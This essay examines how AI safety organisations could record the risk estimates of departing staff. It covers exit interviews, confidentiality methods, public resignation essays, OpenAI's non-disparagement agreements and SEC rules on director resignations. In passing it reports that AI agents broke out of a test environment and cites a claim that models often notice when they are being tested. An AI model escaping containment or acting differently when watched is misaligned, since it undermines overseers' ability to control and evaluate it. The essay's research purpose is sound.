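Asking "Why are you leaving?" encourages people to give a polite reason, such as "for a job in London", which reveals nothing about their views on AI. They can't give that answer when asked for a probability. An interview meant to capture beliefs should therefore ask directly for a risk estimate before asking why the person is leaving.

The question needs fixed wording so that earlier and later answers can be compared. It could be "What is the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity before 1 January 2100?" Every member would answer it on joining and again on leaving, and the interviewer would date both answers. A second question could ask how much of the danger the group's work is likely to remove. This would separate people who have come to think the danger is small from those who think it is large but see no hope of reducing it.

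New members may overstate their estimates, since they want to fit in and have just persuaded somebody to hire them. If a recruit privately believes 15 per cent but says 30 on joining and 15 on leaving, the record will show a loss of belief that never happened. The group should ask for the first estimate only after it has made the job offer, and the answer should go directly to whoever will conduct the exit interview, not through the employer.

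The interviewer also needs answers from stayers. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared a hospital's exit interviews with a study that followed nurses before any of them resigned, and notes that the interviews lacked a comparison group and earlier measurements. Exit interviews about risk estimates would have the same weakness. If leavers' estimates fall by 12 points between joining and leaving, and the estimates of people who joined at the same time and stayed fall by 9, most of the leavers' fall probably reflects something that everyone learned, and only 3 points distinguish them from the stayers. Without the stayers' answers, the whole fall would look like disillusionment.

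The interviewer should come from outside the organisation. A research firm reported in Quirk's, a market research magazine, that its interviewers spent 45 minutes with each of a client's former employees, who said they would have been less candid with the company's own staff. The firm was advertising its services, but the claim is plausible and fits what the Sydney leavers feared. Holtom, too, could think of no disadvantage of an outside interviewer except the cost. In AI safety, the interviewer must also be independent of the field and its funders. A university survey team or a commercial pollster would qualify, but a friendly organisation in the same field would not.

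There is also a case for interviewing leavers three to six months after their last day, when they have usually settled into a new job and depend less on the old employer's goodwill. Workforce, a magazine for personnel managers, adds that people may not yet have examined their strong feelings when they leave. Yet in Johns's survey, 87.5 per cent of those who gave a time said their organisation held the interview on the final day.

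Delaying the interview loses some people. Campion had no forwarding address for 55 of the university's former staff, and 61.5 per cent of the rest replied. The new job may also change what a person believes. A researcher who moves from a safety group to an AI company and gives an estimate of 8 per cent six months later may have left with that view or picked it up from new colleagues. The interviewer can reduce both problems by collecting a written estimate in the person's last week and holding the conversation some months later. If the two estimates differ, the interviewer can ask why, but cannot always tell whether the person changed their mind or became more candid.

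An hour would be more than enough time for the leaver to give two probabilities and explain what had changed them.

### How many answers make a safe average

People give their reasons for leaving more accurately when the employer keeps the answers confidential and uses them only in combined form. Feldman and Klaas found this in 1999, according to *The Use of Exit Interviews in the U.S Lodging Industry* (Deale, Stalcup and colleagues, 2008). Leavers have good reason to want confidentiality. One personnel manager told SHRM about reporting another manager's bad behaviour in an exit interview. The other manager heard about the comments almost at once and lost his temper in front of the office.

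Pooling protects people because many different sets of answers produce the same average. If an interviewer announces that 12 leavers from several groups gave a mean estimate of 14 per cent, nobody can work out who said 3 and who said 30. With only two leavers, each can work out the other's answer from the mean. If the published mean is 16.5, the one who said 30 knows the other said 3. SHRM notes more generally that small employers, and those that few people leave, will find it hard to promise confidentiality because the source of a comment may be obvious.

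Even a large pool can give someone away if the interviewer updates it after each departure. Anyone who has seen the average before and after can recover the newest answer:

newest answer = n × new average − (n − 1) × old average

where n is the number of leavers so far. If nine leavers averaged 20 per cent and the figure falls to 18.3 after the tenth, the tenth said 183 − 180, or 3 per cent. The interviewer should therefore publish in batches. Batches fail in their turn when everyone agrees. If five leavers average 2 per cent, none of them can have said more than 10, and the whole field will know that all five are doubters.

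A minimum batch of ten would be a sensible precaution, but a group of 20 that loses 15 per cent of its staff a year would need more than three years to fill one. The batch's average would also be imprecise. The 24 leavers in the example had estimates with a standard deviation of 19 points, so an average of ten such estimates has a standard error of 6 points. A field of 1,100 with the same rate of leaving would produce 165 leavers a year. If 100 of them answered, the standard error would be about 2 points, and no individual would be at much risk. But a director could not tell from a field-wide average whether their own staff were losing faith.

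If leavers don't trust even the interviewer, the interviewer can also use the randomised response technique, which König and colleagues recommend for sensitive subjects. In one version, the interviewer asks whether the leaver's estimate of the risk is below 10 per cent. The leaver secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes doesn't show what any one leaver believes, because it may be due to the coin. If 70 out of 100 leavers say yes, about 50 of those answers came from heads. The other 20 came from the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully, so around 40 per cent of leavers put the risk below 10 per cent.

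The coin adds noise, however. With 100 leavers, the standard error of that 40 per cent is about 9 points, compared with 5 if they had all answered a direct question truthfully. The interviewer would need three and a half times as many leavers to match that precision. A small group could learn almost nothing this way, even though its leavers most need the protection.

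## Departure essays and public resignations

Some people who leave give up confidentiality and publish their reasons in a departure essay, which may be a long article or a few posts on social media. Such an essay combines exit with voice, so it could show whether the writer's view of the danger had changed, in which direction and by how much, which a departure alone can't. Writers often give the direction of the change but very rarely put a number on it.

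### Resignations by people who fear AI

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but thought they must reach superintelligence first because any rival would be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

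Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This describes his colleagues' belief rather than his own, and "could" is consistent with a probability of either 1 or 60 per cent. A numerical estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who had stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment research. He replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees of AI companies are generally more concerned.

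The replies suggest that Coxon's fear was not unusual among his colleagues, though someone who knew only that he had left might have guessed that he was more frightened than they were. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* concludes that Coxon and Hubinger both think the risk is real and disagree about whether to keep working when rivals won't stop. The resignation was therefore informative mainly because it prompted people who stayed to speak. But those who spoke were a handful of people who agreed with Coxon, and Marks gave no figures for the claim about seniority.

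Even Hubinger's figure is hard to compare with others. Nolan set it beside the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical researcher, asked about humans losing control of advanced AI, gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That question covered a wider range of disasters than Hubinger's "kill all humans". A researcher writing in the newsletter Interconnects credited Hubinger for being that specific, since people who discuss existential risk often mean quite different things. The same researcher thought complete extinction too improbable to discuss, but AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure well worth debating.

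Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's warning included no emails, screenshots or specific incidents, and quoted two other journalists who felt the same. There may have been no misconduct to document. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. He could not document future conduct, but a probability and the reasons for it would have given readers a claim they could dispute.

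Earlier resignations from AI companies were mostly about the employer. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *OpenAI Exodus*, a list of that year's safety departures, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly once it neared artificial general intelligence. Both reasons imply that the two men thought AI was dangerous, but neither indicates whether their views had changed. Mrinank Sharma's letter to colleagues at Anthropic was broader. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reports that he was worried about a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

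William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned in February 2024. His post about it described some of his work there but gave no reason for leaving, and when someone asked why, he answered "no comment".

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is an exception because he has stated a probability, putting the odds of a catastrophe from AI at 10 to 20 per cent. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, since a senior employee's warnings would have reflected on the company.

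### The founders of Mechanize

Departures in the other direction are harder to find. In the best-known case, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the research group Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize. The company aims to automate the whole economy by building simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do ordinary jobs. Epoch studies AI progress and had received money from funders concerned with AI safety, so some people in the field regarded the new company as a betrayal.

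The three who left Epoch had been expressing scepticism about the usual arguments for AI risk for some time, including in long public recordings of debates. An observer who saw only the departure would probably have inferred that they had just stopped fearing AI, which was roughly right about their beliefs but wrong about the timing. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, had also grown more sceptical about the risk and favoured faster development, yet he stayed. People who had listened to the debates therefore learned about a business plan from the departure, but nothing new about what the three believed.

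When the founders announced the company, they wrote about abundance and economic growth. Seven months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered the safety field more fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to people who had told them that their work would destroy the world. They objected that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text to which a critic could respond. One reader answered that Yudkowsky had long ago dealt with people who accept only empirical evidence. Whatever its merits, the essay is of a kind that Trammell's filter should make scarce, since it comes from critics who know the arguments well.

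Barnett also came close to giving an estimate when he wrote that the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AIs, seems extremely unlikely over the next several decades. But his definition excludes a future in which AI systems kill every human and survive. Even if "extremely unlikely" means 1 per cent, that figure should not be compared with Hubinger's of more than 10 per cent, because the two men were describing different events.

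Barnett left Epoch but still considers himself an effective altruist in the ways that matter to him, though he complains that slowing AI down has become a "sacred" value in the community. A prominent member had called him a sellout and a traitor on X, which another member thought unreasonable. Others planning a reassuring departure essay will probably have seen the attack.

Sevilla said he had tried to be open about his growing scepticism, but some of his changes of view went unrecorded because they were frequent and took time to communicate.

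### People who left effective altruism over AI

Writers who leave effective altruism because of its interest in AI tend to object to its priorities. *Why I'm leaving*, by someone who had rarely posted on the movement's forum, describes the movement's shift from practical projects to speculation about the far future. The writer especially disliked its habit of accepting ever smaller probabilities in return for ever larger benefits. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion people is worth as much as saving 10,000 people for certain. One can reject that comparison without disputing the probability or the size of the benefit, so the essay doesn't reveal the writer's own estimate of the risk.

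mathbabe's *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024) comes a little closer. The unnamed interviewee had worked for a charity that asks students to pledge 1 per cent of their future income. He or she spoke of a "slim chance" that AI takes over and tries to kill everyone, and thought this a poor reason for everybody to work on AI safety. The interviewee also admitted knowing very little about the subject. We learn a good deal from the interview about narrow career advice and calculated recruitment on campuses, and almost nothing about AI.

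Departures are harder to interpret when people have many grievances. One disillusioned member listed ten in early 2025. Disagreement with forecasts that human-level AI is near came first, but the list also included sexual harassment, racism, jargon and the movement's high opinion of itself. Any of these might have been enough, and the writer may not know which mattered most.

*Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* does explain a change of belief. Its writer, a mathematician and computer scientist by background, argued that the everyday words people use about AI are misleading, and had found no argument for the risk that remained convincing once restated in more precise language. Readers can test this by restating the arguments the same way. The writer also admitted to having wanted cosmic significance, even though a technical career already offered wealth, fun and respect. That desire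 may well explain why someone believed in the danger, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

*Changing the world for the worse*, by a former employee of an effective altruist organisation, describes nearly the opposite worry. The writer quit the month FTX collapsed and had stayed out of the field since. They had come to fear that spending on AI safety had mostly made AI more capable, and would no longer attempt anything large without being sure it would help. One reader agreed that some safety workers may do more harm than good, but replied that certainty is far too high a standard.

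The writer gave this explanation years later. At the time, the decision was not "really deliberate". The writer was burned out and long believed the motive had been a selfish wish to be happy. An exit interviewer in 2022 would probably have written down "burnout". It is hard to tell whether the later account is more accurate or only more flattering, perhaps even for the writer.

### Who writes

No one has counted whether worried leavers write departure essays more often than reassured ones. Counting the essays would be possible, though tedious, but the number of leavers who wrote nothing is unknown.

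Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, and all were warnings. Such coverage suggests that worried people write more, but AI companies also employ far more people than safety groups do, which could produce the same pattern. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff and a safety group with 50 both lose a tenth of their people each year, and one leaver in 50 writes an essay. The company will produce ten essays a year and the group one every ten years, although their leavers are equally likely to write. Journalists also have little reason to report that someone has become less afraid.

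There is still some reason to expect a real difference, because someone who thinks the danger is small has less reason to keep discussing it. The founders of Mechanize had critics to answer and a company to defend, but a researcher who leaves to join a bank has no such reason to write. If their case is typical, people who leave reassured and write about it will tend to be those who have gone into the AI business, and readers will suspect their motives.

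Even a modest difference could mislead anyone who treated the essays as a sample. Ten communities like the one of 100 members, with the same departures, would have 240 leavers in all. Suppose half of the leavers who put the risk at 70 per cent write an essay, a tenth of the others do, and every writer states an estimate.

| Risk estimate | Leavers | Share who write | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
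| 10% | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| 70% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| All | 240 | 13% | 32 |

The leavers' average estimate is 14 per cent, but the average in the essays is 28, close to the stayers' average of 30. Someone who read all 32 essays would therefore conclude that leavers and stayers hold similar views on average, and that departures had not distorted the community's estimate.

These cases are too few to show whether the leavers who write publicly tend to be the angriest, the most famous or the most financially secure, and they include only those that somebody noticed. Hinton was famous, but Coxon was not, and *Why I'm leaving* describes its writer's contributions to the forum as negligible. Anger is not conspicuous in most of these texts.

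How much attention a departure message gets depends heavily on luck and timing. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Leike's post in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Sharma's letter in its first 48 hours. Forlini counted more than 150 million within two days for Coxon's message, which Lichtenberg considered nearly identical to Leike's. By the time Coxon's appeared, the public had turned against data centres, and AI agents had broken out of a test environment. Lichtenberg also mentions what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and so spreads further. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon's was more accurate than Sharma's.

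### The agreements OpenAI's leavers signed

Some leavers say nothing because they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the employer. OpenAI's was unusually severe. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from mid-2024, reports that since at least 2017 the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. From about 2019, those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

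Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote that he had signed only to keep his shares (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose shares that made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

A secret agreement not to criticise the company makes a leaver's silence impossible to interpret. Suppose that 40 of every 100 leavers have a serious criticism, and that half of these would publish it if they were free to. Then 20 would publish and 80 would stay silent, including 20 critics, so silence would lower the chance that a given leaver was a critic from 40 per cent to 25. If the agreement silences everybody, the chance remains 40 per cent, but people who don't know about the agreement will still infer 25.

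Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement in which he said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that within days the company released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause and promised not to cancel their shares. It also dropped the clause from its standard departure papers. The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

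*Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI, of whom five had publicly reported their release. To find out who was still bound, the post borrowed the idea of a "warrant canary", a notice on a telecommunications company's website stating that it has never received a secret order for customers' data. The company takes the notice down if it receives such an order. Former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI would say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more conspicuous.

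The scheme's weakness is that people have many reasons not to announce that they are free to criticise. One former employee had been released from the promise not to criticise, but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, and had to ask permission to mention either. Piper had heard privately from many people whom OpenAI had released, most of whom had not commented publicly.

Non-disparagement terms may not even have been the main obstacle. A former employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could not recall that the threat of a financial penalty had ever affected a decision. This person thought that three other things did more to suppress criticism:

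- confidentiality agreements, which cover anything an employee has learned on the inside
- the companies' informal power to withhold collaboration or make life difficult for former colleagues
- researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts

All three remained after OpenAI changed its policy. The first may also explain some of the vagueness that annoyed Coxon's readers, since such agreements forbid people to publish internal emails and screenshots. Someone leaving could usually publish a bare risk estimate under either kind of agreement, because it reveals no secret and criticises no one by name.

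A California statute in force since January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced models from preventing or punishing certain reports by employees who work on safety risks. The report must concern a specific and substantial danger to the public, and must go to the authorities or to someone inside the company with power to act on it. The statute doesn't protect an essay posted on X. It also doesn't help a safety researcher who has concluded that the danger is small, because that person has no danger to report.

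### Whether to believe people who leave

Sociologists of religion have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust former members. When new religious movements alarmed the American public, much of the evidence against them came from people who had left. David Bromley and Anson Shupe described many of these accounts as "atrocity stories", which ex-members told in a standard form to audiences who wanted to hear them. The British sociologist Bryan Wilson went further, arguing that scholars and courts should not readily treat a disaffected ex-member as a reliable witness. Such a person has to explain why they joined something they now despise, and the easiest explanation is that the group deceived them.

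The public also hears from an unusual selection of former members. Bromley distinguished people who leave quietly, on terms the group accepts, from those who join its organised opponents. When Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left controversial groups, about two-thirds felt wiser for the experience, and only about one in ten felt duped or brainwashed.

Other scholars answered that stayers are biased too. A member who has given a group ten years, most of their friendships and perhaps their savings has strong reasons to think well of it, and may fear displeasing its leaders. Benjamin Zablocki compared the accounts of leavers and stayers from one religious community and found them about equally reliable. Sometimes leavers are the better witnesses. Deborah Layton escaped from the Peoples Temple settlement at Jonestown, Guyana, in May 1978 and swore in an affidavit the next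 month that its members were rehearsing mass suicide, and more than 900 people died there that November.

Layton reported events that an investigator could have checked. Other researchers can also check a former AI researcher's claim, such as Coxon's statement to Axios that models often realise they are being tested. Nobody can check a risk estimate this way, so readers can only examine the argument and consider the writer's interests. Those interests give readers about as much reason to doubt people who stay as people who leave. The founders of Mechanize will profit if the world decides that AI is safe enough to build quickly, while safety researchers may lose their grants. Readers who discount the first group for this reason ought to discount the second as well.

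Giving something up to leave is good evidence that a person means what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from the company's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Forlini, otherwise critical, gave him credit for the sacrifice. Dorothy Martin's followers also made sacrifices for their beliefs, but the flood they expected did not come.

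### Fifteen thousand exit stories from Reddit

The largest study of departure stories uses Reddit, a website of user-run forums. Many of these forums, such as r/exmormon and r/exvegans, are for people who have left something. In *Exit Stories*, Phadke (2025) searched the names of 13 million forums for words such as "ex", "former" or "recovery" and found 2,463 with at least 100 subscribers. Phadke then checked these by hand, added a few that earlier researchers had studied, and kept 131 in which members told personal stories of leaving.

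The forums held nearly 1.2 million posts. Phadke labelled 4,656 of them by whether they were exit stories, trained a language model on the labels and applied it to the rest. In tests, 91 per cent of the posts the model picked out were exit stories, and it found 89 per cent of all the exit stories. Phadke added answers to questions such as "What made you leave?" from these forums and from general ones. This gave about 106,000 stories, most of them about religion, so Phadke analysed a random 5,000 of the religious stories and all the others.

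| Subject | Forums | Stories analysed | Different writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 114 | 5,000 | 4,217 |
| Manosphere | 3 | 1,966 | 1,327 |
| Conspiracy theories | 3 | 851 | 414 |
| Politics | 9 | 765 | 652 |
| Lifestyle (mostly diets) | 2 | 6,205 | 5,081 |

The "manosphere" is a loose set of online movements about masculinity, many of them hostile to feminism.

Phadke drew up 15 categories of reasons for leaving from existing theories, including Hirschman's, and revised them after reading 250 stories. Phadke combined doubt and exposure to contrary evidence because writers often mentioned them together, and separated moral disagreement from conflicts of identity, such as that of a man who realised he was gay and drifted out of the manosphere. GPT-4 then marked each story with every reason that applied.

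The reasons for leaving differed a good deal by subject. People who left religions mostly wrote about strict control and moral conflict, former vegans and carnivores about their physical health, and former members of the manosphere about how it had lowered their self-esteem. Contradictions and contrary evidence were most prominent in the stories about politics and conspiracy theories. Claims of fact help hold these groups together, as they do the AI safety field. But people who gave up conspiracy theories also wrote a great deal about their mental health and moral objections, and Phadke concludes that correcting false information is not enough to bring people out. If members of other belief communities are at all similar, those who change their minds about the facts will often have other reasons for leaving too.

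The sample can't show how common each reason is among all leavers. People who lose interest in a conspiracy theory do not usually look for a forum of former believers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 leavers drift away and 100 reject the theory after seeing contrary evidence. If 1 per cent of the drifters and 20 per cent of the others write about leaving, the drifters will produce 9 stories and the others 20. Contrary evidence will then appear in 69 per cent of the stories, although it persuaded only 10 per cent of the leavers.

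The 851 stories about conspiracy theories came from only 414 writers, so some people told their story more than once. The wording of a question also affected the answers. Phadke notes that people asked what made them leave gave shorter accounts built around a turning point. An audience of fellow leavers may well encourage some explanations over others, as Bromley and Shupe suspected opponents of new religions did. Like most exit interviews, the study has no comparison group of people who stayed, and many people who still believe in a conspiracy theory have presumably seen the same contrary evidence.

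## Rules that require departing directors and auditors to give reasons

Nobody has to write a departure essay, so the public hears only from leavers who choose to write one. But American law requires a public company to tell investors when a director or auditor leaves, and in some circumstances to tell them why.

### What the company has to file

Public companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, on Form 8-K, which anyone can read online. Under Item 5.02 of the form, a company has four business days to report that a director has resigned or refused to stand for re-election because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, if an executive knows of the disagreement. According to Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, the company must briefly describe the disagreement that it believes caused the departure,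 even if there were other causes.

*The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, by Eckstein and Granov, describes the director's right of reply. The company must give the director a copy of its report. The director may respond with a letter saying whether the report is correct and, if not, what is wrong with it. The company must file that letter within two business days. If there was no disagreement, the company need only report the departure and its date.

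The four days start when the director gives notice of a decision to resign. Under SEC guidance, the notice need not be in writing. *Director Resignations* (2025) describes a case in which SEC staff questioned whether Klotho Neurosciences had reported a resignation on time, which put at risk the company's right to use a short form for registering new shares.

A company can't avoid the rule by treating a dispute as an internal matter. In 2006 Thomas Perkins left the board of Hewlett-Packard because the board had asked another director to resign after an investigation into leaks. The company reported no disagreement, but the SEC took the view that a dispute about how a board handles such a case concerns the company's policies and practices.

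Item 4.01 of the same form covers a change of auditor, the outside firm that checks the company's accounts. The company must give the date and state whether the auditor resigned, declined reappointment or was dismissed, as the law firm Sidley explains. It must also report any disagreement from the past two financial years that the auditor would have mentioned in its audit report if the two sides had not settled it. According to Perkins Coie, another law firm, the company then shows the auditor this disclosure, asks for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees, and files that letter too.

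According to SEC guidance, the company should also report if the auditor declines to write, but no such report is made of a director's silence. Stachnik (2003), in *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants*, notes that the American accountants' professional body also required auditors to write to the SEC when they stopped working for a client, so the regulator did not depend on the company alone.

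### Four filings out of 3,825

Companies very rarely report that a director left over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Forms 8-K filed between 2016 and 2024 by companies now in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Of these, 3,825 concerned the resignation of a director or senior executive, and only four, or 0.1 per cent, cited a disagreement. Twelve directors left in those four cases. The percentage slightly understates the rate for directors, because the filings include executives, whose reasons for leaving companies do not have to explain. But even if half the filings were about executives, the rate for directors would be only 0.2 per cent. Eckstein and Granov cite an earlier study, covering 2004 to 2012, that found a rate of 1.6 per cent among independent directors, who have no job at the company or other close tie to it.

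Investors learned little from the four filings. Six directors left the energy company Williams in 2016 after failing to remove its chief executive, and the Wall Street Journal reported this a day before the company filed. Four directors left Bio-Rad Laboratories in 2017 over personnel and governance, and the company gave no details. Directors' own letters can be just as vague. Akers (2018), who resigned from the board of a company he had co-founded, cited significant differences over the board's policies, the management's accounting and the new lawyers, but did not explain any of them.

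Most departing directors probably have no disagreement to report, and many are old enough to retire. Eckstein and Granov suspect that many disagreements are concealed, but their examples do not prove it. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company reported only that he would not stand for re-election, and journalists later wrote that he had objected to its spending on virtual reality. But journalists had reported at the time that he wanted to concentrate on electing political candidates, so the objection may not have been why he left.

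Directors have strong reasons to be discreet. Other boards may regard someone who resigns in protest as a troublemaker. Directors also receive much of their pay in shares, which tend to fall when a quarrel becomes public. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, even resigning can be legally risky. Three directors of Puda Coal resigned after learning that the chairman had allegedly sold off most of the company's assets for his own benefit. In 2013 a judge allowed shareholders to sue them, partly because they had left the company in his sole control.

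Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues provide better evidence of concealment in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (2018). They found that independent directors were more likely to resign when the company was about to do badly, and tended to give harmless reasons that nobody could check. In an earlier version, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, they found that companies performed poorly before and after a resignation if the director gave a vague reason or none. A bland reason is therefore slightly informative, though the director did not intend it to be.

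### What departures predict with and without a reason

The information added by a stated reason is easiest to see in share prices. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) studied 52 announcements of outside directors' resignations from between 1990 and 2003. The current rule dates from 2004, so these directors had mostly chosen to give their reasons. A third cited other professional commitments, 23 per cent blamed uncooperative management, and 13 per cent gave no reason. Dewally and Peck classed half the announcements as "conflict", including those without a reason, and the other half as "busy".

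Over three days, share prices in the conflict group fell 3.1 per cent more than market movements would imply. At that rate, a director with $1 million of shares would have lost $31,000 by speaking out. Prices in the busy group did not change significantly. When directors gave no reason, prices fell an average of 1 per cent over two days, so investors seem to have treated silence as mildly bad news.

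The companies in the conflict group then replaced senior managers more often, and their shares outperformed the market over the next six months. This looks like Hirschman's recovery mechanism, in which the board learns from the stated reason what to fix. But the shares had done badly beforehand and might have recovered anyway, and seven of the 26 companies were later delisted. Dewally and Peck also compared the announcements with 52 departures that the press had not reported. Most of those directors were retired and in their mid-sixties, which supports the innocent explanation for most silence.

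*Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) uses a statistical model to find the departures that were not innocent. The model estimates a director's chance of staying another year from facts such as the director's age, attendance and other jobs, and the company's recent performance. The paper calls a departure a surprise if that chance was more than 75 per cent. About 30 per cent of the 7,154 departures it covers, from 2,282 companies between 1999 and 2010, were surprises.

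In an average year, 18.8 per cent of companies suffered a bad event, meaning a suspicious correction to their accounts, a lawsuit for fraud, a badly received takeover or an extreme fall in the share price. The figure was about 3 percentage points higher after a surprise departure and unchanged after an expected one. The version published in 2017 has the same result for lawsuits, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect (2017).

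A rise from 18.8 to about 22 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Even the unexpected exit of a well-informed person from a carefully documented post is weak evidence of trouble, and detecting the effect took about 2,000 such exits. Share prices fell by only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent over the seven days around a surprise departure, far less than after the announcements in Dewally and Peck's conflict group. The two studies cover different companies and periods, so the comparison is rough.

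Fahlenbrach and colleagues also asked whether the departures caused the trouble. They looked at 124 directors who had died in office, since a death removes a director unexpectedly but can't be a response to a coming lawsuit. These directors' companies did not have significantly more bad events overall. More likely, the directors who chose to leave saw trouble coming. But 124 deaths is a small sample, and the departures themselves may have contributed to extreme falls in the share price.

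Hardly any of these directors shared what they had seen. In a subset of 361 departures with no other company news around the same date, only two of the surprise departures cited a disagreement. The subset included about 108 surprise departures, if they were as common there as in the full sample. The other directors may still have obeyed the rule. A director who leaves to avoid an expected lawsuit may have no disagreement to report, and the rule does not require directors to share forecasts.

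### Which parts a belief community could copy

A belief community wants to know what departing members forecast, so it should not copy the question about disagreement with an organisation's operations, policies or practices. A researcher whose risk estimate has fallen from 30 per cent to 3 may have no complaint about any of these, and could truthfully report no disagreement. The procedures around the question are more useful, but a belief community has few of them.

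| | Director | Auditor | AI safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it clear who holds the post? | Yes | Yes | Only for employees and fellows |
| Is there a date of exit? | Yes | Yes | For the job, but not for the change of belief |
| Who must report it? | The company | The company | Nobody |
| Can the leaver reply? | Yes, by a letter that the company files | Yes, and the company must ask for the letter | Only by publishing independently |
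| Who punishes a false report? | The SEC | The SEC | Nobody |

The company's duty to report is particularly valuable because the person leaving doesn't have to speak first. A director who would never call a press conference may still correct a false account once it is in print. The penalty matters less, since the SEC rarely uses it. The SEC ordered Hewlett-Packard not to break the rule again but did not fine it. Perkins had objected in front of the board, however, so the SEC could establish that Hewlett-Packard's report was wrong. There would be no similar way to prove that a researcher who writes an estimate of 30 per cent privately believes the figure is 3 per cent.

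An institute could still keep a standing page of leaving statements. Each would give the person's post, leaving date and answer to a fixed-wording question asking for their risk estimate. It would also record whether a change in that estimate contributed to the decision to leave. Eckstein and Granov want companies to state explicitly whether there was a disagreement. A compulsory yes or no would be useful here for the same reason, since an omission can mean anything. The leaver could add an explanatory paragraph, and the institute could publish a reply beneath the statement but not edit it.

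Everyone who joins the institute should agree to explain their reasons if they leave, and the institute should ask everyone who does. The director rule requires an explanation only when there is a disagreement, so giving one amounts to an accusation. If someone who is moving to Lisbon with a new partner files the same form as a disillusioned researcher, filing it implies nothing about either of them.

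A funder could supply some of the missing enforcement by requiring each institute it supports to report how many people left during the year and how many of them it asked for a statement. The funder could withhold the next payment if the institute had failed to ask or had altered an answer. Because one foundation provides so much of the field's philanthropic money, a single grant condition could cover many institutes. The funder could not make people answer honestly and should not try to. As with exit interviews, an outside body with no ties to the field or its funders should collect the answers and run the page.

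Fellowship programmes would find the scheme easiest to adopt, because they know who their fellows are and when each fellowship ends. But most fellows are then looking for a job in the field, so they have more reason than usual to give the expected answer. Finishing a fellowship also doesn't mean leaving the field, and if a fellow loses faith two years later, the statement they filed will be out of date.

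### Pressure, stock answers and exposure

A supervisor who is about to write a leaver's reference can influence the leaver's statement just by asking to see the draft. Leavers should therefore send their statements straight to the outside body, and no money or shares should depend on what they write. This would not remove pressure from the next employer, because a researcher who joins an AI company may not want an estimate of 57 per cent published under their name.

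Many leavers would probably write something bland, as directors do. If asked for a number, they could not write "personal reasons", but they could still choose a safe number. Suppose the ten leavers at 2 per cent in the community of 100 all wrote 30 per cent because their colleagues usually said that. The average across leavers and stayers would be 29.2 per cent instead of 26.4. That is about as wrong as if the ten had refused to answer, but harder to notice because no answers would be missing.

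Refusing to file would not protect them either. Suppose five of those ten decline, along with two of the other 14 leavers, and the page names everyone who declined, as the auditor rule would suggest. A reader who knew these rates should then think there is a 71 per cent chance that a person who declined puts the risk at 2 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for leavers in general. The community would learn something from the refusals, but the people who wanted privacy would lose some of it, and future doubters would notice.

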